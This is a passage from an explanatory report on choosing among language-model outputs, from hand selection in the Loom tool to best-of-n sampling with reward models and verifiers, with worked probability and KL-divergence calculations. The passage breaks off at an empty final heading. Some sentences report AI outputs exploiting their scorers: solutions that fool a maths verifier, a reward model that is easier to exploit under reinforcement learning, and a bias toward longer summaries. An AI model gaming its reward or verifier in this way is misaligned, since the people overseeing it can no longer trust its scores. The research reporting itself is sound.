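# From human branch selection to automated tree search over language model outputs

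## How text is generated and chosen in branches

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict how a text continues. Given the same story opening twice, it will usually produce different continuations, so a person or program has to choose which to keep. Around 2020 and 2021, people often made this choice by hand, and a few built tools for it, such as Loom (2021), a writing interface that stores a model's continuations as a tree and lets a person choose among them. Over the same years, researchers began to automate the choice. Some used reward models, which learn from human preferences to score texts. Others later used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which allocates search effort according to the average results of trial runs through each branch.

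A Loom user and a tree search program do similar things. This section explains the mechanics of both, as background for asking whether the builders of automatic search used anything they learned from people who steered models by hand, or developed their methods independently.

### Tokens, sampling and temperature

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, which often contains tens of thousands of tokens. A standard formula turns those numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. A separate procedure picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the longer text. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the text before it.

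The simplest way to pick the next token is sampling, which means drawing one at random in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature changes these probabilities. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways to generate text from a trained model, defines temperature as a number that divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescaling. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At temperature 1 they stay the same. At 0.5 they become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 2 they become roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches 0, the most probable token is always chosen, so every run gives the same text and there are no alternatives to choose between. People tend to use a moderate temperature.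 According to HBG Library's *code-davinci-002*, an author page for a book that an OpenAI model wrote and three people edited, the editors "almost always" set it to 0.7.

People sample text instead of searching for the most probable text because the most probable text is often bad. *Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search* (Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier finding that an exact search for the most probable output of translation models returned the empty sentence more than half the time. Welleck and colleagues explain how this can happen with the example of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but anyone flipping the coin is extremely unlikely to see it.

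Users of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had the same confusion about its "best_of" option. The option generated several continuations and returned the one to which the model gave the highest probability, which was not necessarily the one the user wanted. *Rethinking best_of in GPT-3* describes people who repeatedly ran the largest version with this option on and still got nothing good enough.

### Why repeated runs form a tree

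Each token the procedure picks is added to the text used to predict the next one, so two runs that share their first three tokens but differ in the fourth can produce quite different texts. Many runs from the same opening form a tree, with the opening text as its root and a split wherever runs diverge. A branch is one of several continuations of the same text, and it can itself be continued.

In *Multiversal views on language models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) based an argument about writing with GPT-3 on this picture. They argued that such a model generates a multiverse of possible texts, and they thought human imagination worked in a similar way. In purely technical terms, the tree for a vocabulary of V tokens contains V^N possible texts of length N, almost all of them gibberish with next to no probability. The number of texts the model spreads its probability over is therefore the more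 useful quantity.

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) estimates the size of the tree with a branching factor. This is the total entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's output, divided by its length in tokens, N, and then exponentiated. It gives the number of equally likely next tokens that would produce the same uncertainty, on average, at each step. If the branching factor is B, the model's uneven tree is effectively about as large as a regular tree with B branches at every token, which contains B^N complete texts.

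### Base models and tuned models

The width of this tree depends heavily on the model's training. A base model has learned only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model has had further training to behave like an assistant, usually on examples of good answers and on human preferences between answers. Yang and colleagues compared the two in the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 50 samples per prompt, on tasks from exam questions to story writing. The base models had a branching factor two to five times higher. At the start of the output, the gap could reach a factor of ten, with 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the instruction-tuned one.

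If the last two figures held for five tokens, the base model would have about 250,000 effective openings and the tuned model between two and three. Someone who asked the tuned model for ten continuations would mostly get the same one. *Generative AI mode collapse* describes how a model's outputs start to sound alike after such training, and how some models refuse to write poems that do not rhyme.

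Yang and colleagues also found that the branching factor tends to fall as a text gets longer, even in base models, so someone choosing by hand usually has the most options early on. Adding something unexpected to the text could raise it again, which suggests that a writer can widen the tree below a point in a branch by typing a surprising sentence there. They hypothesize that tuning mostly steers a model onto narrow paths that the base model already had, because starting a base model's answer with a few assistant-like words, such as "Sure", is enough to narrow it. The branching factor counts tokens rather than meanings, so it can't show whether two differently worded continuations tell the same story.

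### The loop of selection

The selector is the person or program that decides which branch to keep. Either kind of selector gets several candidate continuations, judges them, keeps one or a few, and extends those with new candidates. If everything below some point turns out badly, the selector goes back to an earlier branch and tries another.

In Loom, the user sets how many continuations the model produces and how long they are, as *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation* explains, then reads through them and chooses where to continue. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, automated this kind of selection when it used OpenAI's GPT-4o on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer, from a few examples, the rule that turns one grid into another. Its program had the model write about 5,000 candidate solutions per puzzle as computer code. It kept the 12 most promising, showed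 the model what each one output on the examples, and collected about 3,000 attempted repairs, roughly 250 for each. The process resembles what a Loom user does, but no person read the candidates along the way.

Some methods never return to a partial text they have dropped. Beam search, for decades a standard method in machine translation, extends a fixed number of partial texts at each step, keeps the most probable results and discards the rest. Tree search, as the term is used here, can return to a partial text that it set aside.

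### A small tree, and how to count the choosing

If a model writes four alternative paragraphs to continue an opening text, then four continuations of each of those, then four of each again, it produces 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 paragraphs, or nodes, not counting the opening. These form 64 finished three-paragraph texts. If a person instead keeps one paragraph out of four at each level, the model writes only 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 paragraphs.

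The usual measure of how much choosing went into a text is bits of selection, the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates from which the selector chose one. Choosing one of four candidates is 2 bits. Bits add up over successive choices, so three such choices make 6 bits, as much as one choice out of 64. The three choices require generating only 12 candidates in total, while the single choice requires 64.

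| Way of choosing | Paragraphs generated | Finished texts compared | Bits of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow the full tree, keep the best finished text | 84 | 64 | 6 |
| Keep one of four at each level | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| Write 64 separate texts, keep the best | 192 | 64 | 6 |
| Write 4 separate texts, keep the best | 12 | 4 | 2 |

The last two rows show best-of-n sampling, which draws n complete outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. With 12 paragraphs generated, it gives 2 bits, while choosing at every level gives 6. But choosing at every level requires the selector to judge a first paragraph without knowing where it leads. If the best of the 64 endings follows a first paragraph that looked dull, a selector who chooses step by step and never goes back will miss it.

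Selection procedures with the same number of bits can also change the output by different amounts. Welleck and colleagues give a formula for how far best-of-n sampling moves the output from what the model would have written unaided, measured by KL divergence. It is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. The formula comes from ranking everything the model might write by score, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. An ordinary sample is equally likely to land anywhere on that scale, while the best of n lands at height u with density n·u^(n−1), and the average logarithm of that density is the formula. The limit is 0.92 bits for n = 4 and 4.58 bits for n = 64. Three choices out of four therefore shift the text by at most 2.75 bits, compared with 4.58 for one choice out of 64, though both count as 6 bits of selection. For each choice, the limit is up to 1.44 bits below the bit count, and this gap occurs three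 times in the step-by-step procedure.

The count is also accurate only if it includes every candidate the selector looked at. Someone who dislikes all four continuations, draws four more and keeps one of those has chosen from eight, which is 3 bits, but a tally of only the last four gives 2. Whole branches that a writer explored and dropped before publishing belong in the count too. A reader needs the full count to judge how impressive a model's text is.

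### What changes when a program chooses

A person using a branching tool can pick one of four paragraphs because it is the funniest, without having to define "funny". For a program to choose, someone must write the standard down or train a model to imitate it.

Welleck and colleagues describe this as a series of approximations. The goal is output the user would find acceptable, which usually nobody knows how to measure. A reward function approximates acceptability, and a scoring function that a computer can run approximates the reward. Each step can lose part of what the user wants. Little is lost when the task allows a mechanical test, such as checking whether a program reproduces the example grids, though passing the examples does not prove that the program has the right rule. Prose has no such test, so it is usually judged by a learned score.

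Leblond and colleagues scored translations without comparing them to human ones, by measuring how closely the words of the output match the words of the source sentence. The score proved a poor stand-in for translation quality. On English to German, the model's plainest output scored 83.0 and the human reference translations scored 81.4, so a selector using this score would choose the model's output over the human translation. The researchers guessed that the model follows the source more literally. They acknowledged that the score was imperfect, but they needed it only to compare search methods.

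The other difficulty is that most scores make sense only for a finished text, while a tree search must decide about unfinished ones. A value function addresses this by estimating, from the part written so far, how good the finished text will be. Leblond and colleagues trained one and used it to guide several kinds of search, including MCTS. Ordinary beam search still did better when the score compared the output with a hidden reference translation, because the value function had to predict the score without access to the reference. MCTS and other methods beat beam search when the score needed no reference. Loom users make the same sort of estimate whenever they find a first sentence promising, and they do it without any training data, which was perhaps their main advantage over the programs.

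### What would count as a transfer

Automatic search resembles the tools for choosing branches by hand, but the dates give reason to doubt that it grew out of them. Leblond and colleagues, all at DeepMind, published their tree search over text in 2021, the year of Loom. They took the search method from game-playing programs, and the idea of guiding a text search with a value function from 2017 work on translation and image captions. Best-of-n sampling is older still, and Welleck and colleagues trace it to work on parsing sentences in the 2000s. Once a model's output forms a tree, there is little to do with it except propose, judge and extend branches, so separate groups could easily have arrived at the same method independently.

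Transfer therefore means something narrower here, a documented passage from steering tools to automation. Four kinds of evidence can establish it.

- A cited idea. The people who built an automatic method name a steering tool, or something its users wrote, as the source of a part of it. A bare entry in a list of related work is weaker, since it proves only that they knew of the tool.
- Shared authors. Someone who built or used a steering tool also worked on the automatic method. Knowledge could then have travelled, though it remains open whether it did.
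- Reused code. The automatic system runs on software from a steering tool. This is the easiest to check, but code for storing and displaying a tree may carry no idea about how to choose within it.
- Reused records of choices. People's picks among branches, saved while they worked, later train a reward model or another selector. Taste can pass over this way even if nobody ever put it into words.

Missing evidence is harder to interpret, because people talk and try each other's tools, and papers may not mention it. If no document connects a method to the hand tools, the fair conclusion is "no documented transfer". Calling the method independent requires a traceable origin elsewhere, such as the one Leblond and colleagues give for theirs.

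## 2020 to 2021: people choose the branches by hand

### From a retry button to a tree

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which the player types what a character does and a language model writes what happens next. In the summer of 2020 it was the only public way to use GPT-3, according to a writer who goes by janus and spent hours a day in the game. About two years later, janus described the experience from memory in an appendix to *Cyborgism*, an essay on using language models to help with AI safety research. The appendix is the fullest account of how Loom came about.

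janus soon stopped playing the game as its makers intended. They let the model write long stretches and pressed "retry" for a new passage whenever the last one spoiled the story. Each retry took about 15 seconds. The model's first attempt was typically far below what it could produce after enough retries, and often several alternatives were worth continuing, but the game had no way to keep more than one. janus saved the others in linked Google documents, which soon grew unmanageable, and then copied passages by hand into a diagram laid out as a tree.

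Next, janus wrote a web app that ran many copies of the game at once through automated browsers. It showed up to a dozen continuations side by side and let janus edit the whole text as one document, though it still didn't store the branches as a tree. The stories improved so sharply that janus was at times almost convinced that someone had swapped in a stronger model, though nobody had. This is one person's impression, and janus was also gaining practice over the same weeks, so having more continuations to choose from may not explain all of the improvement.

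One of these stories described a "Loom of Time" and included its operating manual. janus believed that the model could only have written this because they had been choosing passages close to what was already on their mind. When OpenAI gave them direct access to GPT-3, they built the tool they had wanted and called it Loom.

*Preface to Simulacra and Simulation* credits the idea of the model as a multiverse with helping to inspire Loom, but practical need was at least as important. Reynolds and McDonell wrote that the demand for a branching tool grew out of using GPT-3 as an ordinary writing assistant, as users looked for better ways to organise its output.

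### What Loom showed its users

Reynolds and McDonell's 2021 paper describes an interface that closely matches Loom, though the paper doesn't use that name. The program's public code repository, socketteer's *loom*, lists the same tree and reading views, chapters and bookmarks. The tree view shows passages as connected nodes. A user can collapse a branch, move it under a different passage, or "hoist" a passage so it acts as the root. The reading view shows one passage and everything leading up to it as continuous text.

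Trees soon grew too large to follow from node to node, so Reynolds and McDonell added search, chapters, bookmarks and tags. They also noticed that users kept a separate text file open for passages they liked, and added notes that aren't tied to any one place in the tree. A later user guide, also titled *loom*, has pages on pruning, filtering and splicing branches.

The code repository also documents a display of probable next tokens, which the 2021 paper doesn't mention. The user types an opening, and the program plots possible continuations as blocks. The user can click a block to zoom in on it, then plot what might follow. If the user supplies an existing continuation, the program colours its path black among the alternatives. The user can also select a token in a text, step through alternatives the model might have written, and swap one in.

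Another feature decides where to branch. Reynolds and McDonell explained that splitting the text every fixed number of tokens works badly because the model sometimes gives a single token a probability above 99%, and forcing a second option there leads to incoherent text. Their alternative draws different tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the program will nearly always produce a single branch where one token has a probability of 0.99. Where three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15, it will produce at least three branches.

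This gave a program part of the operator's job, since it found the forks and left the choice between them to a person.

### The operator's procedure

Loom sped up what janus had been doing with the retry button. In *Cyborgism* they call it "manual iterative rejection sampling". Rejection sampling is a statistician's term for drawing at random and throwing away whatever fails a condition, so by the time of writing janus understood the procedure as a hand-run version of a known algorithm. It works roughly like this:

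1. Generate several continuations of the current text. The number isn't fixed, because janus stops when something is good enough. That can take fewer than five candidates or more than a hundred.
2. Choose one and carry on from it.
3. Decide where to branch again. This is usually no more than a paragraph further on, and janus picks the point deliberately.
4. If a small push would help, type it. This might be the first half of a sentence or a single word, which the model then continues.
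5. Prune branches in which the model has made a mistake or lost the thread, and return to an earlier point to grow a new one.

janus usually wrote very little, partly because they liked styles that they found hard to write in themselves. They worked almost entirely with base models, since tuned models offer too little variety to choose from. Their largest tree came to about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch was about 300, so someone who read that branch from start to finish would see 3% of the text.

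Reynolds and McDonell were warier of writing by selection alone. When their interface made it easy to generate text but hard to edit it, users relied almost entirely on the model's output, which the researchers called a passive workflow. This could be fun and was an efficient way to explore alternatives, but they wanted the writer's imagination to shape the text too. They therefore worked on making editing easier. They also let a passage have more than one parent, so that a writer could join separate storylines, which a model that only extends text never does by itself.

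janus, by contrast, claimed surprisingly precise control from selection and small edits. The two views are compatible if the difference lies in whether the person choosing has somewhere to go.

### Better text, and where the text should go

An operator who picks among continuations can decide what the writing is about, and can also improve it by dropping paragraphs that are dull, garbled or inconsistent with earlier events. GPT-3 could take in only a limited stretch of text at a time, but Reynolds and McDonell's users found long stories surprisingly easy to keep consistent, often through selection alone.

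Two continuations of a story can be equally well written, but a mysterious mentor may turn out to be kind in one and treacherous in the other. Choosing between them settles both what happens next and what the mentor was like all along, which the story had left open. Reynolds and McDonell distinguished dynamic multiplicity, the many futures that could follow from one situation, from interpretational multiplicity, the many situations that fit the same words. janus valued selection because the model invents different facts in different branches, and the operator decides which of them become part of the story.

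A program can learn something useful about quality from readers' ratings, because most readers would reject the same garbled paragraph. But no standard for direction is fixed in advance. Whether the mentor should be treacherous depends on what the writer wants at that moment, and janus almost always expected their purpose to change along the way. A writer could choose a destination at the outset and have a program score each branch by its distance from it, but they would then lose the chance to discover a better one. Even so, *Cyborgism* warns that people would be tempted to record human steering and automate it.

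janus also noticed that they could steer any feature of a story, but only so many at once. Bits of selection explain why. One choice among eight is 3 bits, enough to settle about three yes-or-no questions on which the model is evenly split. If only half the candidates are well written, insisting on good writing uses up one of those bits, and the operator has about two left for the plot.

### Why choosing paragraph by paragraph is so cheap

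Suppose a story has ten paragraphs, and one in eight of the paragraphs a model generates is good enough to keep, whatever came before it. An operator who samples until one is good enough will generate eight candidates per paragraph on average, or 80 for the whole story. Each choice applies 3 bits of selection, so the story receives 30 bits in total.

Someone who filtered whole stories instead would need all ten paragraphs of a story to be good. The chance of that is one in 8^10, so they would have to generate about 1.07 billion stories on average, or more than ten billion paragraphs.

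The method works better because janus didn't fix the number of candidates. A batch of exactly eight contains no good paragraph about 34% of the time, so an operator who always drew eight and kept the best would get ten good paragraphs in only about 1.5% of stories, even though this also counts as 30 bits. Drawing until a paragraph passes uses extra samples only where earlier ones have failed.

The calculation assumes that the operator can judge each paragraph as soon as it is written. This fails for a detective story whose opening matters only because of a clue that becomes important at the end. If nobody can judge anything until the last paragraph, the operator again needs a billion attempts.

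Going back repairs some of this. An operator who realises at paragraph six that paragraph four was a mistake throws away three paragraphs and needs about 24 more candidates to replace them. That is little extra work, as long as the operator notices mistakes quickly.

The assumption probably understates the benefit in one respect. *Cyborgism* points out that everything a model has written affects what it writes next, so a mistake in the text makes further mistakes more likely. Removing a mistake early should therefore improve the later candidates too. If the share of good paragraphs rose from one in eight to one in four halfway through the story, the last five paragraphs would take 20 candidates instead of 40. This might partly explain why janus's stories seemed to improve so suddenly.

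### Counting the choices and disclosing them

Readers of the finished story see its ten paragraphs but not the 70 that the operator rejected. Such hidden selection caused arguments almost as soon as people began to post GPT-3's writing. One blogger published a conversation with GPT-3 imitating a well-known writer, and confirmed that they had often generated several responses and kept the best. A reader felt misled because the selection had hidden that the model couldn't stay coherent over long stretches. Another reader already assumed that people cherry-picked any GPT-3 text they posted, and wasn't sure that a disclaimer would help. The blogger then posted five unselected answers to each of two prompts, including one that was just "Yes."

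Readers made the same complaint about *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten that quoted a story janus had made with GPT-3. In the story, which imitates a popular piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, a professor explains magical books that hold many possible versions of their own plot. The blogger presented it as the closest thing he had seen to characters working out that they were inside GPT-3. One reader said they couldn't tell how impressed to be without knowing how many branches janus had considered. Another pointed out that the text had been selected twice, since janus chose the branches and the blogger then chose the story.

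janus did usually publish a count of bits of selection, according to one commenter, but readers disagreed about whether it should include abandoned branches. Suppose a writer reaches a good story with 4 bits of selection, tries a hundred other versions, finds nothing better and publishes the original. A count along the published path still gives 4 bits, while one critic argued for at least the logarithm of a hundred, which is 6.6. The smaller number is an accurate record of how that text came about, but the critic's is the better one for judging the model.

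A tally of a writer's choices can also miss most of the steering if it ignores the words they type. Typing a word to which the model gave a probability of one in a thousand steers the text by about 10 bits, as much as choosing one of a thousand candidates. Choosing one of eight candidates three times adds up to 9 bits.

Another reader proposed a way to count the bits used in going back. At each step, the writer divides the possible outcomes into two equally likely halves and either picks one, which uses one bit, or flips a coin, which uses none. With 2 bits, a writer can generate three paragraphs and then choose among four options: any of the three paragraphs, or a return to the previous point. Going back uses as many bits as continuing, so the total includes choices made on abandoned branches.

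### Measuring the human share of a text

*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much of a text came from a person. A language model calculates how surprising the finished text is, first by itself and then given what the person typed. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the text's probability, and the human contribution is the fraction of it that the person's input removes. If a text carries 1,000 bits of surprise by itself and 400 given the person's input, the human contribution is 60%.

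They tested the measure on news articles, poems, and abstracts of papers and patents, with 2,000 source texts of each type. Models polished a complete text or wrote a new one from a summary, a title or, for every type except poems, a subject of a few words. The measured contribution fell as the input shrank, as it should. Human annotators agreed with the measure about which of two texts had more human contribution in 95.93% of 1,500 pairs, but the test left out close calls, where the scores differed by 0.1 or less. In logs of real conversations, a request to rewrite the user's own passage in the second person scored about 0.93, while a request for 50 words on an animal that is half elephant and half mouse scored 0.16.

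The measure counts only a person's input, so a Loom user who types one sentence and then makes ten careful choices gets no credit for the choices. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that selecting and compiling a model's output may be a significant creative contribution, and that this could matter for copyright.

Counting the bits of selection as part of the human contribution wouldn't fix the problem. In a text with 1,000 bits of surprise, 30 bits of selection would raise the human share by only 3 percentage points, even if those choices determined the whole plot. The researchers caution against equating informational contribution with creativity.

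They also offer a version that needs only the finished text and estimates the minimum a person must have supplied. It would probably do even worse here, because a Loom story consists mostly of text the model generated.

### How useful was it?

The evidence that any of this helped people write was weak. Reynolds and McDonell had five beta users, who together with GPT-3 produced the equivalent of thousands of pages. Three of them reported a sense of creative freedom they had never imagined. Reynolds and McDonell praised the stories highly, but they were judging the output of their own tool, and they reported no comparison with writers who used GPT-3 in a plain text box or didn't use it at all. They also found that flaws in the interface could easily overwhelm users or damage users' sense that the work was their own. *Cyborgism*, which recommends Loom as a model for other tools, concedes that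 much of the evidence for its approach is anecdotal.

janus wanted help with alignment research, which is work on making AI systems do what people intend. They used GPT-3 to explore concepts, draft posts from outlines and simulate discussions between researchers. Their verdict was that it had not been "massively directly helpful" for the research, because the model was still too weak. Base GPT-3 models weren't good enough to be of much use for formalising ideas, for instance. The intensive period lasted only about six months, after which janus turned to other things.

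janus did claim large indirect benefits, chiefly a better understanding of how language models behave. Their best example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. janus says that they wrote about it in 2020, two years before most people recognised its value. They add that others who used GPT-3 heavily also knew about it early on, so the discovery may owe more to long hours with the model than to the branching tool.

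## 2020 to 2022: a learned score picks the best of n samples

While janus was choosing continuations by hand, researchers at Google and OpenAI were automating the choice with best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n complete outputs. The early versions differed mainly in where the score came from.

### A chatbot ranks its own replies

In January 2020, *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) described Meena, a Google chatbot trained on 40 billion words of social media conversation. Meena used a method called sample-and-rank, in which it drew N replies at random and returned the one to which it gave the highest probability.

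When the question was "Why do you like the ocean?", most of the top beam search replies were small variations on "I don't like the ocean, I love it." The random samples included a reply about snorkelling and a marine biology degree in Hawaii.

Human raters judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, and the researchers averaged the two percentages. Choosing among 20 replies scored about 10 points higher than taking the first one. Replies chosen from 400 samples made less sense than replies chosen from 20, probably because the most likely text is often bad and drawing more samples gets closer to it.

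GPT-3's "best_of" option ranked its outputs in much the same way, and users discussing it in 2020 cited Meena. So some people who steered models by hand knew about automatic ranking early on. One of them had tried to train GPT-2 on preferences and reported that this hadn't worked very well.

### Learning a score from comparisons

A reward model scores a text by estimating what people would prefer, instead of by the text's probability. Researchers usually train it on pairs of texts in which a labeller has picked the better one. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. He adds that the chosen answer can be wrong, as long as it is better than the alternative.

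The usual way to turn these choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every text a single number r, its reward, and assumes that the chance of someone choosing text A over text B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. If A's reward is 1 point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is 2 points higher, the chance is 88%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the chance, so the zero point is arbitrary.

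In practice, the reward model is a language model with its last layer altered to output one number. Training adjusts it to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, it tries to reduce this loss:

loss = −ln P(chosen text over rejected text)

Suppose the model scores A at 0.8 and B at 0.3, which gives A a 62% chance of winning. The loss is 0.47 if the labeller picks A and 0.97 if the labeller picks B. Training then raises the score of the chosen text and lowers the other. The size of the gradient on each score equals the probability the model gave to the outcome that didn't happen, which is 0.38 if the labeller picks A and 0.62 if the labeller picks B, so surprising choices change the model more.

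Putting every text on one scale is a strong assumption. If half of readers want a story's mentor to be kind and half want him to be treacherous, both versions get the same score, and a program that ranks by that score has no basis for choosing between them.

### Summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied this to summaries of Reddit posts. They collected 64,832 comparisons, in which labellers picked the summary that would better convey the post to someone who couldn't read it. On a subset of the comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time and the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so no score could have matched everyone's choices.

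On news articles, which it hadn't trained on, the larger reward model matched labellers' choices 66.5% of the time, about as often as labellers matched one another (66.9%). When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model preferred the original 97.2% of the time. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When a labeller had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time and the model only 62.6%.

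The team used the score in two ways. The main one was reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the language model so that it writes higher-scoring text. Labellers preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

The other method was best-of-n sampling, which requires no further training of the language model. When the two methods reached the same average score, labellers judged their summaries to be about equally good.

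The researchers also used best-of-n to compare scoring methods. They drew up to 2,048 summaries per post and chose among them with either reward models or ROUGE, an older measure that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. As n grew, the summaries chosen by ROUGE stopped improving sooner than those chosen by reward models, and at a much lower quality.

### School maths

A maths answer can be checked, so its score doesn't have to come from anyone's taste. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, wrote a set of 8,500 school maths problems and trained a verifier, a model that estimates the probability that a solution is correct. They did this in three steps:

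1. They trained a GPT-3 model, the generator, on the training problems for two passes.
2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a program labelled each one by whether its final answer was right.
3. They trained the verifier on those labels.

For each new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked one. With 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), this system slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that gave a single answer. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that adding the verifier improved performance about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. The verifier didn't help when there were few training problems.

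Some labels were wrong, because a solution that reached the right answer through bad reasoning still counted as correct. A small verifier with a large generator did much better than the reverse, so the researchers suspected that the verifier often relied on fairly crude cues.

Performance improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then declined. "Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" attributed the decline to "the risk of finding adversarial solutions that fool the verifier." Letting several top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer improved results further, since the others can outvote a wrong solution that happens to score well. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 solutions and about 30 with 3,200.

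The verifier gave an estimate after every token, so it could in principle have scored unfinished solutions. Cobbe and colleagues used it only to rank finished ones, and later work scored single steps.

"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" stopped training its generator after two passes over the training data because further training made the solutions less varied. janus preferred base models for the same reason, because choosing among candidates helps only when they differ. The OpenAI researchers and janus each seem to have learned this from their own experiments.

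### Web research

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) applied a learned score to a task closer to research. It trained GPT-3 to type commands into a simple web browser, collect quotations and answer questions with references. It collected about 6,000 demonstrations from people using the same browser and about 21,500 comparisons between answers, of which about 16,000 trained the final reward models.

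WebGPT's best system drew 64 answers and kept the one its reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, and to answers from the same model without selection 68% of the time. When the model was instead trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model, people preferred its answers to that same baseline's only 58% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, win rates of 68% and 58% correspond to leads of about 0.75 and 0.32 points.

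Nakano and colleagues suggested several reasons why selection did better than reinforcement learning. With 64 attempts, the system could visit many more websites and judge in hindsight what it had found. They also trained the reward model mostly on answers from best-of-n and from the model trained only to imitate the demonstrations, which may have made the reward model easier to exploit through reinforcement learning than through selection. Combining the two methods added little, possibly because reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied.

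For a given computing budget, a larger model with fewer samples could beat a smaller model with more. The efficient combinations in the experiments were 4 samples for a 760-million-parameter model, 16 for 13 billion and 64 for 175 billion.

WebGPT also called its method rejection sampling, the term janus later used for choosing outputs by hand. janus's procedure is closer to the statistical meaning, since WebGPT always drew a fixed number of samples.

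### No documented link to Loom

Meena and the summarisation work appeared in 2020, before Loom, so neither can have drawn on it. The maths and WebGPT papers appeared in late 2021, when a link was possible, but neither cites janus or Reynolds and McDonell, and neither Reynolds nor McDonell co-wrote either paper. OpenAI's recorded choices came from contractors whom the researchers had told what to look for, not from users of steering tools.

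Best-of-n with a learned score counts as a development independent of Loom. Stiennon and colleagues traced their reward model to work on ranking search results and to earlier projects that trained models on human feedback. Nakano and colleagues followed them closely. The system most like Loom in these papers is a 2020 storytelling system by Nichols, Gao and Gomez, which Cobbe and colleagues cite. It drew several continuations of a story and ranked them with a model trained on workers' preferences. It also predates Loom.

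### How far best-of-n moves the text

As explained earlier, the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is the average logarithm of n·u^(n−1), where u is the winner's height on a scale that ranks everything the model might write by score, from 0 to 1. Stiennon and colleagues used the resulting formula to compare their systems. It follows in three steps:

1. The factor n·u^(n−1) is how many times more likely selection makes a text at height u. Its average logarithm over all winners is ln n + (n − 1) × (the average of ln u).
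2. For one ordinary sample, −ln u follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The winner has the smallest of n such values, and the mean of the smallest is 1/n. The average of ln u is therefore −1/n.
3. The divergence is therefore ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 8 this is 2.08 − 0.875 = 1.20 nats (units based on natural logarithms), or 1.74 bits, which is less than the 3 bits needed to name one of eight candidates.

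A program that picked one of eight samples at random would still need 3 bits to name its pick, but the divergence would be zero because its output would have the same distribution as a single sample. Selecting by score can make a text at most eight times as likely, which is 3 bits, and only the highest-scoring text the model could write gets the full factor. A winner at height 0.9 becomes 3.8 times as likely, which is 1.9 bits.

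Selection makes texts below height 0.74 less likely. About 9% of winners still fall below that height, because sometimes all eight candidates do. Averaged over all winners, selection raises log probability by 1.74 bits.

This calculation assumes that no two candidates tie. If a tuned model writes the same answer eight times, selecting the best one has no effect, so the real divergence is smaller.

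### What choosing among eight is worth

The formula doesn't depend on how good the score is. Keeping the candidate that came last alphabetically would also move the output by 1.20 nats. The benefit depends on how closely the score follows true quality.

If score and quality are jointly normal, each follows a bell curve and the relationship between them is linear. When both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, a text's quality equals ρ times its score plus a remainder independent of the score, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality. Selection depends only on the score, so the remainder averages zero among the selected texts. The average gain in quality is therefore ρ times the average gain in score.

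The best of eight draws from a bell curve lies about 1.42 standard deviations above the mean on average. If the score's correlation with quality is 0.5, the average gain in quality is half that, or 0.71 standard deviations. A perfect score would raise average quality to about the 92nd percentile of the model's outputs, while this one raises it only to about the 76th.

| Candidates | Bits to name the winner | Divergence in nats | Divergence in bits | Gain in score | Gain in quality (correlation 0.5) |
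|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.20 | 1.74 | 1.42 | 0.71 |
| 64 | 6 | 3.17 | 4.58 | 2.34 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5.91 | 8.52 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

Improving the score can help more than adding candidates. With a correlation of 0.5, the score would need nearly 300 candidates to do as well as a perfect score choosing among eight. Raising the correlation to 0.6 would help as much as going from 8 candidates to 14.

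### When more choosing makes the text worse

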